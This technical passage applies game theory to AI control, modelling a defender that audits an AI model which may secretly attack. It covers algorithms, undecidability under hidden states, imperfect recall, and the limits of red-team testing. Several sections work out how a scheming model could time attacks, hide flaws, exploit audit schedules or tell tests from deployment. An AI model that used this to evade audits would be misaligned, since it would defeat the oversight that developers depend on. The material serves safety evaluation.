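According to *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth* (Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues), simple stochastic games were for decades among the few combinatorial problems in both NP and coNP with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The fastest known algorithms took subexponential time. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) studies one that removes a random action, solves the smaller game in the same way, and then checks whether the removed action would improve the result. If one player controls *n* states with two actions each, the algorithm makes at most *e* to the power 2√*n* improvements on average. For 100 states, that is about 500 million, compared with 10³⁰ possible rules for choosing actions. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed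 Points* (Feodorov and Haslebacher, 2026) reports the first subexponential algorithm that doesn't rely on random choices.

In October, OpenAI reduced the time to quasipolynomial with an algorithm for turn-based games that have chance moves and are scored by the long-run average. For an input of length *L*, the algorithm takes at most 2 to the power O((log *L*)²) steps, where O(·) hides a constant factor. It finds the states whose value is at least zero. Subtracting a threshold from every payoff lets it test for values of at least that threshold, and a series of such tests finds the exact value. The result extends to simple stochastic games, because *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) had shown that an efficient algorithm for either kind of game gives one for the other. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release,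 lists the algorithm in a family that also covers parity games, which computer scientists use to verify software.

Quasipolynomial time is a large theoretical improvement but still slow. For an input of length *L* = 1,000, with the hidden constant set to 1, the bound is about 10³⁰ steps. An exponential bound of 2 to the power *L* would be about 10³⁰¹ steps.

Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached quasipolynomial time in the same month with a different method. OpenAI's method uses the structure of the games, in particular the fact that raising the guesses never lowers the values of the one-round games. Soleymani and Farina use only the property from the proof of Shapley's equation, that the procedure *T* never increases the largest difference between two lists of guesses. They look for a fixed point, a list that *T* leaves unchanged.

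The algorithm keeps a cube, with one dimension for each state, that always contains the fixed point. In each round and each dimension, it moves one of the two opposite faces inward by an eighth of the cube's side. To avoid cutting off the fixed point, it has to determine whether the point is close to the lower or the upper face. If the point is in the middle, either face can move. After 104 rounds, the cube is less than a millionth of its original width, however close *γ* is to 1.

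The hard part is choosing the faces. The algorithm splits the dimensions into two halves and solves a smaller problem on each. From the results, it can determine which face to move, but only when the fixed point lies in a very thin layer next to a face. It therefore repeats the test many times and combines the answers by majority vote, using boosting, a machine-learning technique that builds a reliable predictor from many weak ones. For *d* states and a reasonable number of digits, the running time is at most exponential in (log *d*)³, which is somewhat larger than OpenAI's bound for turn-based games.

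### Chance and opposition together

A game with one player and chance is easy to solve because it is a Markov decision process, which a linear program can solve. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) showed in November that games with two players and no chance are also easy to solve. Dorfman and Zwick had called this a major open problem a month earlier. For a turn-based game of size *N* with *k* chance vertices, the algorithm finds exact values and optimal rules in at most *N* to the power O(2ᵏ) operations. This bound is polynomial for any fixed *k*, including zero, and doesn't depend on how many digits the payoffs and probabilities have.

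The algorithm removes the chance vertices one at a time. It replaces a chance vertex with a final payoff *x* and solves the remaining game. It then uses the resulting values to compute the average at the original vertex. The payoff *x* was too low if the average is above it and too high if the average is below it.

The tired-auditor game has a chance vertex that follows a light audit in which the model waited. If we guess *x* = 0.3 for this vertex, solving the rest of the game gives *F* = 0.3 and an average of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the guess is too high. If we guess *x* = 0.1, we get *F* = 0.2 and an average of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the guess is too low. At *x* = 0.18, the guess equals the average.

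To find the exact *x*, the algorithm runs the method for the smaller game with *x* left as an unknown. Whenever it must compare two quantities that depend on *x*, it tries the value at which they are equal, which takes another full run of the smaller method. Removing one chance vertex therefore roughly squares the number of operations, which doubles the exponent. With ten chance vertices, the exponent grows by a factor of about 1,000.

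This growth comes from the method, not the games themselves. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which are the turn-based games discussed here. The algorithm allows any number of chance vertices, so turn-based games can be solved in polynomial time even when they combine chance with opposition.

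A lemma in the paper by Lu and colleagues leads to the same conclusion for simple stochastic games. It gives an algorithm that finds an approximate fixed point of any procedure with the property that Soleymani and Farina use, in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of digits required. Soleymani and Farina had already explained that such an algorithm would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games, because a sufficiently accurate approximation determines the exact solution. The algorithm adapts a construction from OpenAI's work on linear programming. It keeps a pool of imaginary bettors, each with guesses about a few coordinates of the answer, and shifts wealth toward those whose guesses fit the evidence. The pool is exponentially large, but many bettors behave alike, so the computer can handle them in groups.

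These advances don't remove the NP-hard problems from earlier sections, such as solving robust Markov decision processes without rectangularity. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that none of OpenAI's October results bring us closer to knowing whether P equals NP.

### When both sides choose at once

The audit game is a concurrent game, because each side chooses without seeing the other's action. Optimal rules in such games can require exact probabilities, which makes their values harder to compute. In the audit game with withdrawal, the inputs are all short decimals, but the value is

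10(√139 − 7)/9, or about 5.32203.

This number is irrational, so a computer can approximate it but can't write it out in full as a decimal. In a larger game, the value may depend on many such roots at once. Approximating the value is then a different problem from comparing it exactly with a threshold.

Asadi and Chatterjee proved that approximating the value of concurrent games with reachability or long-run average objectives is in TFNP. This is the class of search problems that always have a solution and in which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The corresponding yes-or-no problem, deciding whether the value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold, is in both NP and coNP.

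For turn-based games, such proofs are easy because a rule is itself a short proof. In concurrent games, writing out a nearly optimal rule can take exponentially many digits because of the very small probabilities described in the last section. A 2004 paper claimed that the problem is in NP and coNP for reachability, but its proof was wrong. Later work shortened the rules by writing the probabilities in a compact form similar to scientific notation, but checking the rules still required a subroutine that could solve NP problems. For the long-run average, a nearly optimal strategy may need infinite memory, so it can't serve as a short proof. Asadi and Chatterjee's result removes the need for the subroutine for both objectives.

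Condon's earlier work implied that approximation is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games. This was evidence that approximation is difficult until autumn 2026, but simple stochastic games now have a polynomial-time algorithm. The new algorithms for turn-based games don't settle the concurrent case, so it is still unknown whether approximation is in P.

Exact comparison looks harder. Asadi and Chatterjee proved that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. Starting with 2, only 30 squarings give a number with more than 300 million digits, so a computer can't efficiently find the sign of the difference between two such numbers by writing both out.

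They also showed that exact comparison is in both ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ, which puts an upper limit on its difficulty. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and co-∃ℝ contains those that amount to asking whether such a system has no solution. The earlier upper limit for the long-run average was PSPACE, which contains both classes.

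A defender rarely needs the exact comparison. Its estimates of losses and miss rates are far too imprecise for the fifth decimal place of the value to matter, so an approximation is enough.

### Discounted games

Discounted concurrent games are easier to approximate. In each round, Shapley's procedure solves one small table per state, which linear programming does in polynomial time. The only difficulty is that the procedure needs many rounds when *γ* is close to 1. Soleymani and Farina's fixed-point algorithm avoids this problem and approximates the values in quasipolynomial time. Replacing that algorithm with the lemma from Lu and colleagues makes the time polynomial, even if 1 − *γ* is exponentially small.

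For most deployments, ordinary value iteration is enough. At *γ* = 0.999, which corresponds to 1,000 rounds on average, the general worst-case bound guarantees that about 9,100 steps are enough to compute the value of the audit game with withdrawal to within 0.01. The new algorithms matter when a deployment is expected to last so many rounds that a computer can't run even one step per round.

The fixed-point algorithms for discounted games don't give a polynomial-time method for computing the long-run average in concurrent games. Asadi and Chatterjee explain that a discounted game can approximate that average, but *γ* may have to be doubly exponentially close to 1. Writing down such a *γ* takes exponentially many digits, and the algorithms' running time grows with the number of digits.

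| Game | Problem | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's stationary rule fixed | Adversary's best response | Polynomial, by linear programming |
| Turn-based, no chance moves | Exact value and optimal rules | Polynomial (Lu and colleagues) |
| Turn-based, any number of chance moves | Optimal rules | Polynomial (Kalai) |
| Concurrent, discounted | Approximate value | Polynomial (fixed-point lemma of Lu and colleagues) |
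| Concurrent, reachability or long-run average | Approximate value | TFNP (Asadi and Chatterjee) |
| Concurrent, reachability or long-run average | Exact comparison with a threshold | In ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ, at least as hard as PosSLP (Asadi and Chatterjee) |

### How many states a deployment has

These bounds all depend on the number of states, which is enormous in a realistic deployment. Suppose the state records only whether each of 100 files is clean or contains an attack. The description of the files is short, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and a computer that processed a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to process them all. Even the linear program for checking a fixed rule has at least one constraint for each state, so an algorithm for the full game whose running time is polynomial in the number of states doesn't help.

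A modeler can reduce the number of states by grouping them. If the state records only how many of the 100 files contain an attack, 101 states are enough. This can make the game look safer than it is if some files matter more than others. The guarantee stays valid if the modeler requires the defender to use the same rule throughout a group and lets the adversary choose, in every round, which state in the group applies. This adversary has more power than the real one, so the computed loss is an upper limit on the real loss under that rule, though the real loss may be far lower.

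## Hidden states, private information and limited memory

The algorithms in the last section work only if both sides see the current state, which they usually don't in a control evaluation. If the model has hidden a flaw in some code and no audit has found it, only the model knows the code is flawed. The defender may also know which earlier work it audited when the model doesn't. Over an unbounded horizon, hidden information of this kind can make a game's value uncomputable.

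### Information sets and beliefs

An information set is a group of positions that the player about to move cannot tell apart, so the player must use the same action probabilities at all of them. If we draw the audit game as a tree in which the model moves first, the defender has one information set with two positions, one where the model complied and one where it attacked. A behavior strategy assigns each information set a probability distribution over actions, such as "audit with probability 5/7".

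A player has perfect recall if it never forgets its own actions or observations. Each of its information sets then corresponds to one history of those actions and observations. Garrido-Merchán points out that reinforcement learning divides possible plays in the same way, under a different name.

A belief is a probability distribution over the states that might be the current one. If a single player faces only chance, its belief is all it needs to choose well. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the player doesn't see the state but receives an observation that may depend on it. Let *P*(*s*′, *z* | *s*, *i*) be the probability that action *i* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ and produces observation *z*. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief

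*b*′(*s*′) = Σ *b*(*s*) *P*(*s*′, *z* | *s*, *i*) / *C*, summed over *s*,

where *C* is the total probability of observing *z*. This turns the POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, although there are infinitely many of them.

### Why the defender cannot simply keep a belief

Suppose an attack in the audit game leaves a flaw in the code, which stays until an audit finds it. The defender starts with clean code and skips three audits. If the model attacks clean code with probability *q* in each round, the probability that the code is now flawed is 1 − (1 − *q*)³. This is 0 for a model that never attacks, 0.20 for *q* = 1/14 and 0.88 for *q* = 1/2.

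Evidence doesn't remove the problem, because Bayes' rule needs the adversary's strategy as an input and the defender doesn't know it. Suppose a monitor then raises an alarm, which it does 60 percent of the time for flawed code and 10 percent of the time for clean code. The probability of a flaw rises to 0.60 if *q* was 1/14 and to 0.98 if *q* was 1/2, but it stays at 0 if the model never attacks.

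The defender could compute a belief by assuming that the adversary plays its optimal strategy. The belief would be wrong if the adversary did anything else, just as the assumed compliance rate was wrong for a schemer that waited twelve rounds. However, a rule that depends on the defender's own history of audits and alarms has a guarantee that holds whatever the adversary does.

The general model is the partially observable stochastic game, which Griffin and colleagues used for AI control. In each round, the two sides choose private actions. The state and both actions determine the loss and the probabilities of the next state, each side's private observation, and any public observation. The game also has a starting distribution over states and a number of rounds, a discount factor, or both.

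In a game with hidden states and private information, the defender and the adversary each need probabilities for the other's private history as well as for the state, because the other's next move may depend on that history. In *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025) call the joint distribution over states and both sides' histories an occupancy state. Calculating it requires knowing both sides' strategies, so neither player can do so during the game.

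A belief about a hidden state is easier to update when actions are public. Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, study hidden stochastic games, in which both sides see each other's actions and the same signals but not the state. Only the chance moves are unknown, so both sides can calculate the same belief about the state without knowing each other's strategy. This would fit a deployment in which the defender sees everything the model does but not its effects, though it doesn't fit an attack that looks like ordinary work.

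### A value that no algorithm can approximate

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that planning with a hidden state and no time limit is undecidable, even for a single player who faces only chance and observes nothing. No algorithm can even approximate the player's best probability of reaching a target state. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note that this is true even if an error of 1/3 is allowed.

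A player who observes nothing has no reason to change its plans along the way, so its strategy is just a list of actions. The proof builds a random process for which finding a good list amounts to deciding whether a computer program ever halts, which is the classic undecidable problem. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched the construction in 1989. According to Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, Madani and colleagues were among those who later published it in detail. It has four main steps:

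1. Take a program that uses only two counters, which it can raise, lower and test for zero. Such programs can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they halt.
2. Let the player's actions spell out a record of the program's run, with a counter value of 5 written as five marks. The process checks that each step follows from the one before and that the run ends by halting. Most of these checks need only a little memory, but comparing two long rows of marks seems to need a counter of its own.
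3. Replace that counter with coin flips. As the marks go by, the process flips coins and remembers only whether they have all landed heads.
4. Let the player repeat the record as often as it likes, since such streaks of heads are very rare. The process keeps small tallies of them and accepts or rejects the record once it has seen enough.

*The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (Lipton, 2009) explains the coin flips. To compare rows of *n* and *m* marks, the process runs two contests. The first is two attempts to get *n* + *m* heads in a row. The second is one attempt to get 2*n* heads in a row and one to get 2*m*. If the rows are equally long, both contests are equally likely to succeed. If the lengths differ by *d*, the second is (2ᵈ + 2⁻ᵈ)/2 times as likely to succeed as the first, whichever row is longer. The process also checks that *n* and *m* leave the same remainder when divided by 1,000,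 which takes only a fixed amount of memory. Unequal rows that pass this check differ by at least 1,000, so the second contest is at least 2⁹⁹⁹ times as likely to succeed.

The full proof adds more counting. If the program halts, the player can write out the correct record and succeed with probability above 1 − *ε*, where we can make *ε* as small as we like when building the process. If the program never halts, every record contains an error, and no list of actions succeeds with probability above *ε*. An algorithm that approximated the value could tell these cases apart and so solve the halting problem.

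*Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) gives a shorter proof that shows why the unlimited horizon matters. It starts from a process for which no algorithm can decide whether any list of actions succeeds with a probability *x* above 1/2, and then magnifies the difference between *x* and 1 − *x*. The player first moves left or right with equal probability, then runs the original process many times. In each run, a player on the left stays there with probability *x*, and a player on the right stays there with probability 1 − *x*. Otherwise, the player returns to the start. A player still on the left after all the runs wins, and one still on the right loses.

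If *x* is at most 1/2, the player can't win more than half the time. If *x* is 0.51 and the player makes 100 runs per attempt, it wins about 98 percent of the attempts that end in a win or a loss. But nearly every attempt sends it back to the start, so it needs more than 10²⁹ attempts on average to get a result. With no time limit, the player can make winning almost certain whenever *x* is above 1/2.

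Hidden states can make the problem undecidable even when the process is small. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable for a fixed automaton*, constructed a process with seven states and five actions for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting distribution, whether any list of actions beats a given threshold. When both sides could see the states, the main obstacle was the enormous number of them in a realistic deployment.

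### Which games inherit the result

The result also holds for any class of games that contains every problem in which one blind player tries to reach a target with no time limit. POMDPs contain these problems because their observations can be uninformative. Partially observable stochastic games without a time limit or discounting contain them too, because one player may have no real choices. The result also holds for long-run average objectives, which include reachability as a special case.

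The result applies even to the easiest task from the last section, checking a rule that the defender has already fixed. Suppose the rule uses a finite amount of memory that the model can't see, and the model receives no feedback. The model then faces chance alone, and no algorithm can approximate its maximum probability of causing a catastrophe for every deployment. Testers can try all lists of 10 actions, then 100, then 1,000. The highest probability found so far is always a lower limit on the true maximum and approaches it as the lists get longer, but no general method can determine how close it is.

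The problem is easier for a defender who faces only chance and wants to avoid a bad state. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues report that the best probability of staying safe can be approximated in every POMDP. The difficulty arises for a player trying to reach a state, who in a control evaluation is usually the adversary.

With two players and hidden states, the long-run value may not exist. For games with visible states, Mertens and Neyman proved that one strategy is nearly optimal for every sufficiently long deployment. Chatterjee and colleagues cite an example by Bruno Ziliotto in which this result fails, even though both players see all the actions and lack only information about the state.

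Undecidability applies to a class of games as a whole, so individual games in the class can still be easy to solve. The audit game with withdrawal has no time limit, but it has only two states and both sides can see them, so a quadratic equation was enough to solve it.

### What makes the value computable again

The problem is decidable when the number of rounds is fixed, because there are only finitely many histories. For a single player, deciding whether some strategy reaches a given total is PSPACE-complete, as are the games against nature described earlier.

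A discount factor also helps by making approximation possible. In the audit game, the defender loses at most 10 in any round, so the rounds after the first *n* add at most 10*γ*ⁿ/(1 − *γ*) to the total loss. With *γ* = 0.9, a computer can ignore everything after round 88 and be off by less than 0.01. With *γ* = 0.999, the same accuracy requires about 13,800 rounds, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Madani and colleagues proved that, even with discounting, deciding whether any policy beats an exact threshold is undecidable in general.

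Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues found a condition under which the long-run average works too. They adapted it from the Doeblin condition, which makes the effect of an ordinary random process's starting point fade over time. Their condition requires that for every *ε* there is a number of rounds *m* and a probability *δ* above 0 that work for every pair of strategies. For each pair, there must be a single belief *b* such that, wherever the game started, the players' belief after *m* rounds is within *ε* of *b* with probability at least *δ*.

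Suppose the hidden state is how tired the auditor is, and neither side receives any signal about it. If a fresh auditor takes over with probability 1/10 in each round, whatever the players do, any difference between two starting beliefs shrinks by at least 10 percent per round, so less than 1 percent remains after 44 rounds. Because the distant past has little effect on current beliefs, an algorithm can replace the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid and a record of recent rounds, then solve the result as a game with visible states.

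Chatterjee and colleagues proved that every game meeting the condition has a long-run value. An algorithm that can compute *m* and *δ* for each *ε* can approximate this value, but comparing the value exactly with a threshold is still undecidable. The condition suits losses that recur in a system that keeps returning to normal. It generally rules out permanent changes that depend on how the sides play, such as a withdrawal or a catastrophe, because their effects never fade.

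Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues take a different approach, which allows permanent outcomes but only a single player. They require that the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so a player that learns the state never loses track of it. This covers private types that never change. For example, a defender might know that a model follows one of three fixed programs but not which one. An algorithm can then approximate the defender's best chance of reaching a target, such as exposing the program.

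The signs of the losses can also matter. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) studied a single player who must reach a target with probability 1 at the lowest expected total loss. An algorithm can approximate that lowest loss if every loss is positive, but no algorithm can do so in general if some may be negative, like the defender's −3 for a caught attack. Adding a constant to every loss did not change the best strategy in the one-round audit game, but it can here, because the constant is added every round and some strategies take more rounds than others.

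| Problem with hidden states | Approximating the value | Exact comparison with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One player, fixed number of rounds | Possible | Possible |
| One player, discounted losses | Possible | Undecidable |
| One player avoiding a bad state, no time limit | Possible | Undecidable |
| One player reaching a target, no time limit | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Two players, long-run average | Undecidable, and the value may not exist | Undecidable |
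| Two players, long-run average, Doeblin condition | Possible | Undecidable |

### The sequence form

A two-player game with a fixed number of rounds has a finite tree, so it can be solved by listing every complete plan in a table. These tables can be too large to use, since for ten pieces of work the number of plans had 308 digits. *Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, 1996) replaces the table with a much smaller representation called the sequence form.

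Behavior strategies are also small, but they lead to products of unknowns, which a linear program can't handle. For example, if the defender skips an audit with one unknown probability and then audits with another, the chance of doing both is the product of the two. The sequence form treats that chance as a single unknown, the weight of the sequence "skip, then audit". The empty sequence, before any move, must have weight 1. At each of the player's information sets, the weights of the sequences formed by adding each possible next move must sum to the weight of the sequence that led there.

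In Dresher's game with three rounds and one audit, for example, "audit" has weight 1/4 and "skip" has weight 3/4 in the first round. The 3/4 then splits into 1/4 for "skip, audit" and 1/2 for "skip, skip". The defender divides 1/4 by 3/4 to get the probability of auditing in the second round if it skipped the first, which is 1/3.

A player has one sequence for each action at each of their information sets, plus the empty sequence. In the ten-piece deployment, the defender has 699,051 sequences.

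The linear program for the defender also needs one variable for each of the adversary's information sets, which stands for the worst expected loss from there on. Consider the earlier game in which a quarter of the tasks are sensitive and only the adversary sees which ones. Let *a* be the audit rate, and let *u* and *w* be the contributions of sensitive and routine tasks to the expected loss. The defender minimizes *u* + *w* subject to

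- *u* ≥ *a*/4 and *u* ≥ (28 − 31*a*)/4, for compliance and attack on a sensitive task,
- *w* ≥ 3*a*/4 and *w* ≥ 3(4 − 7*a*)/4, for compliance and attack on a routine task.

The solution is *a* = 7/8, with *u* = 7/32 and *w* = 21/32, so the value is 7/8, as before. With ten kinds of task, the adversary would have 1,024 plans, but the program would need only 20 of these constraints.

Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2000) note in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* that the size of the sequence form is proportional to the size of the game tree. The linear program can therefore be solved in time polynomial in the size of the tree, and researchers have used it to solve versions of poker with millions of information sets. But the tree grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If each side has two actions per round, ten rounds have about a million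 possible endings and twenty have about a trillion.

### Nearly optimal strategies for longer games

Newer methods try to avoid building the whole tree. A November 2025 method by Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues handles the unknown belief by having each player track the set of all occupancy states consistent with its own past rules, whatever the opponent has done. The player can always calculate this set because it depends only on the player's own choices. Escudie and colleagues proved that planning with these sets preserves the game's value and equilibria.

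The algorithm samples a finite number of situations, calculates good rules for them and applies the results to nearby situations. Its error is the computed strategy's exploitability, which is the difference between the game's value and what the strategy guarantees. The bound on exploitability shrinks in proportion to the largest distance between a situation that can arise and the nearest sample. Some versions also discard samples or parts of the solution to save time, but doing both can invalidate the bound.

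The benchmarks are small games of up to ten rounds. In Competitive Tiger, players use unreliable clues to work out which of two doors hides a tiger. With four rounds, three versions of the algorithm had exploitabilities between 0.00 and 0.03. CFR+, an established method for games such as poker, ran out of memory, and an earlier planning method exceeded the two-hour limit. The results were less reliable in a four-round pursuit game on a two-by-two grid, where the exploitabilities were 37, 48 and 1.

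*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, February 2026) reduces the computation needed for each step. The 2025 method improves a rule by solving one large linear program that handles both sides together. The new method chooses one side's rule first and then the other's, using smaller linear programs. This order applies only to the calculation, and the players still move at the same time. The table compares the two methods. MABC is a game about a shared communication channel, and Recycling is a game about robots.

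| Game and number of rounds | 2025 method: time, exploitability | 2026 method: time, exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling, 3 | 5 s, 0.00 | 27 s, 0.00 |
| Recycling, 10 | 23,798 s, 0.05 | 1,616 s, 0.00 |
| MABC, 7 | 3,298 s, 0.04 | 178 s, 0.00 |
| Competitive Tiger, 7 | 1,685 s, 0.06 | 450 s, 0.08 |
| Adversarial Tiger, 10 | 7,648 s, 0.05 | 287 s, 0.02 |
| Adversarial Tiger, 14 | Timed out | 1,840 s, 0.18 |

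The new method is slower on some short games but up to 27 times as fast on the longer ones. Its strategies are usually at least as hard to exploit, though not in Competitive Tiger. But exploitability in Adversarial Tiger rose from 0.02 at twelve rounds to 0.18 at fourteen. An AI agent can take thousands of actions in one deployment, so for now these methods can solve only small models of an evaluation.

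### A player that forgets

The sequence form and the two newer methods all assume perfect recall, which an AI model might not have. Suppose a model succeeds only if it attacks in exactly one of two rounds, and it can't tell the rounds apart. Both rounds are then in the same information set, so the model must attack with the same probability *p* in each. It succeeds with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/2. With memory, it can always succeed by attacking in the first round and complying in the second. If it must attack in exactly one of ten such rounds, its best chance without memory is about 39 percent.

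Kuhn's theorem states that a player with perfect recall can achieve the same results with behavior strategies as with mixed strategies. It doesn't cover the forgetful model, which does better with a behavior strategy. A mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before play begins. The forgetful model has only two plans, "always attack" and "always comply", and both fail, so no mixture of them ever succeeds. The behavior strategy with *p* = 1/2 succeeds half the time.

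Mixed strategies can also be better. Suppose the model knows which round it is in but, in round 2, doesn't remember what it did in round 1. The defender audits exactly one of the two rounds, and the model wins if it attacks only in the unaudited round. With a mixed strategy, the model picks "attack only in round 1" or "attack only in round 2" with equal probability and wins half the time, whatever the defender does.

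With a behavior strategy, the model makes a separate random draw in each round. If it attacks with probability *p* in round 1 and *r* in round 2, it attacks only in round 1 with probability *p*(1 − *r*) and only in round 2 with probability (1 − *p*)*r*. The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. A defender that knows *p* and *r* can audit the round in which a lone attack is more likely, so the model can't guarantee more than 1/4.

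However, the defender can't guarantee that the model wins less than half the time. Whatever probabilities it chooses, the defender audits some round at most half the time, and the model can choose to attack in that round and no other. In behavior strategies, the defender can therefore limit the model's chance of winning to 1/2 at best, while the model can guarantee itself only 1/4. Because these guarantees differ, the minimax theorem fails and the game has no value.

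The theorem fails because its proof requires a player to be able to average any two of its strategies. The average of "attack only in round 1" and "attack only in round 2" is a coin flip between the two plans. A model that forgets the result of the flip can't reproduce that average by randomizing separately in each round. Under perfect recall, a player can average the sequence weights of two strategies instead, because the average of two valid lists of weights is also a valid list.

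As a result, the order of commitment matters again, even though the game is zero-sum. The model wins a quarter of the time if it has to fix its attack probabilities first and the defender learns them, but half the time if the defender has to commit first. The gap closes if the model can see the same random number in both rounds and the defender can't, because the number can replace the forgotten coin flip.

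### Is it safe to assume that a model forgets?

Information sets depend on everything a player can observe, so how much a model remembers depends on the deployment as well as the model. A language model with fixed weights doesn't carry anything from one session to the next by itself, but a deployed model may see the earlier conversation, its own notes, the date or the code it wrote the day before. Any of these can let it tell two rounds apart.

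It is safer to assume that the adversary has perfect recall. A model that remembers can always act as if it had forgotten, so memory never reduces the harm it can guarantee. In the first example, a defender that wrongly assumes forgetfulness expects the attack to succeed at most half the time, when it always succeeds. A defender that wrongly assumes memory overestimates the attack, so it may audit too much but isn't left exposed. Perfect recall also makes the game easier to analyze, since the minimax theorem and the sequence form then apply.

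A defender could try to keep the model from remembering earlier rounds by giving each piece of work to a fresh copy that can't see the other copies' work. This works only if the work gives each copy no clue about which round it is in, much as a model treats a test like a real deployment only if it can't tell them apart.

The safe assumption about the defender is that it has imperfect recall. A guarantee that relies on perfect recall fails if auditors don't share records. Suppose two reviewers each handle one round and have a single audit between them. If each flips a coin to decide whether to audit, neither audits a quarter of the time, and both do another quarter of the time. The defender can avoid this by randomly choosing the whole audit schedule before the first round and telling each reviewer their part of it.

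## What a finite test shows about the worst case

When a game is too large to solve, evaluators can only estimate a rule's guarantee by attacking the rule. A finite number of attacks can show that a rule is worse than its designers believed, but not that it is as good as they believed.

### Tests give lower bounds

Let *L*(*σ*, *τ*) be the expected loss when the defender follows rule *σ* and the adversary follows strategy *τ*. For every adversary strategy that evaluators might test,

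*L*(*σ*, *τ*) ≤ max over *τ*′ of *L*(*σ*, *τ*′) = *G*(*σ*),

where *G*(*σ*) is the rule's guarantee. The inequality follows from the definition of a maximum. It means that the loss in a test is a lower bound on the guarantee, so a high loss refutes a claim of safety and a low loss leaves the claim open.

In the earlier example with an audit rate of 1/2, the guarantee was 3.5, but a red team that attacked one round in ten measured a loss of only 0.8. If the developer had claimed that the expected loss could never exceed 1, this red team would not have refuted the claim. A red team that attacks in a share *q* of rounds measures 0.5 + 3*q*, so it would have to attack more than one round in six to refute it.

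Tests can also rank safeguards in the wrong order for the worst case. Against a red team that attacks one round in twenty, never auditing loses 0.5 on average and always auditing loses 0.8, but their worst-case losses are 10 and 1, respectively.

A test result can differ from the worst case in deployment because it comes from a limited number of trials (sampling error), the tested attacks are weaker than the best one (search error), or the test differs from the deployment (modeling error).

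### Sampling error

Suppose a red team runs 300 trials and the safeguards never fail. If they fail independently with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is just under 0.01. The evaluators can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In general, *n* trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/*n* at the same confidence, so lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. A limit of 1 percent is weak for a large deployment, since it allows about ten failures in a thousand attempts.

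This limit applies only to the adversary used in the trials. With an audit rate of 1/2 and attacks in a tenth of the rounds, 300 rounds of the audit game give the average loss to within about 0.26, and 30,000 rounds give it to within 0.026. The extra rounds bring the estimate closer to 0.8, the average loss against this adversary, but the defender needs to know the worst-case average loss, which is 3.5.

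Sampling error can also make a test too pessimistic. Suppose a red team tries 100 attacks, each with a true success rate of 10 percent, and runs each one 20 times. There is a 68 percent chance that at least one attack succeeds six or more times, giving it an observed success rate of at least 30 percent. The central inequality holds for expected losses, so an observed rate inflated by chance is not a valid lower bound on the worst case. The red team can correct for this by estimating the chosen attack's success rate from fresh trials.

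### Search error

The search error is the gap between a rule's guarantee and the expected loss from the best attack the testers found. Exploitability, which appeared earlier as a score for planning algorithms, is the gap between the guarantee and the value of the game. It measures how much a better rule could reduce the worst-case expected loss. At an audit rate of 1/2, the exploitability is 3.5 − 5/7, or about 2.8. A rule with zero exploitability can still allow a large loss if the game is bad for the defender, so a developer deciding whether to deploy a model also needs to know the guarantee.

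Both quantities depend on the adversary's best response, which is often too hard to compute. *Approximate exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses a learned response instead. It fixes one player's strategy, which turns the game into a single-player problem, and trains an attacker to solve it with search and reinforcement learning.

They first tried the method on small games where they could also compute the best response exactly. In Leduc poker, a simplified card game, a trained agent lost 0.72 per game to a strong opponent. A best response would have won about 2.4 per game against it, averaged over the two seats, and the learned attacker won 93 percent of that. In Liar's Dice, the strong opponent won 0.66 per game and a best response would have won 0.79. An agent's loss to a strong opponent can therefore be close to its worst-case loss or much smaller.

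In a much larger poker game, Timbers and colleagues compared their attacker with an older search method that relied on a hand-written poker rule. Both methods played against simple strategies whose exact weaknesses were known.

| Opponent's strategy | Share of the worst case found by the learned attacker | Share found by the older search |
|---|---|---|
| Always call | 69% | 99% |
| Choose at random | 99% | 65% |

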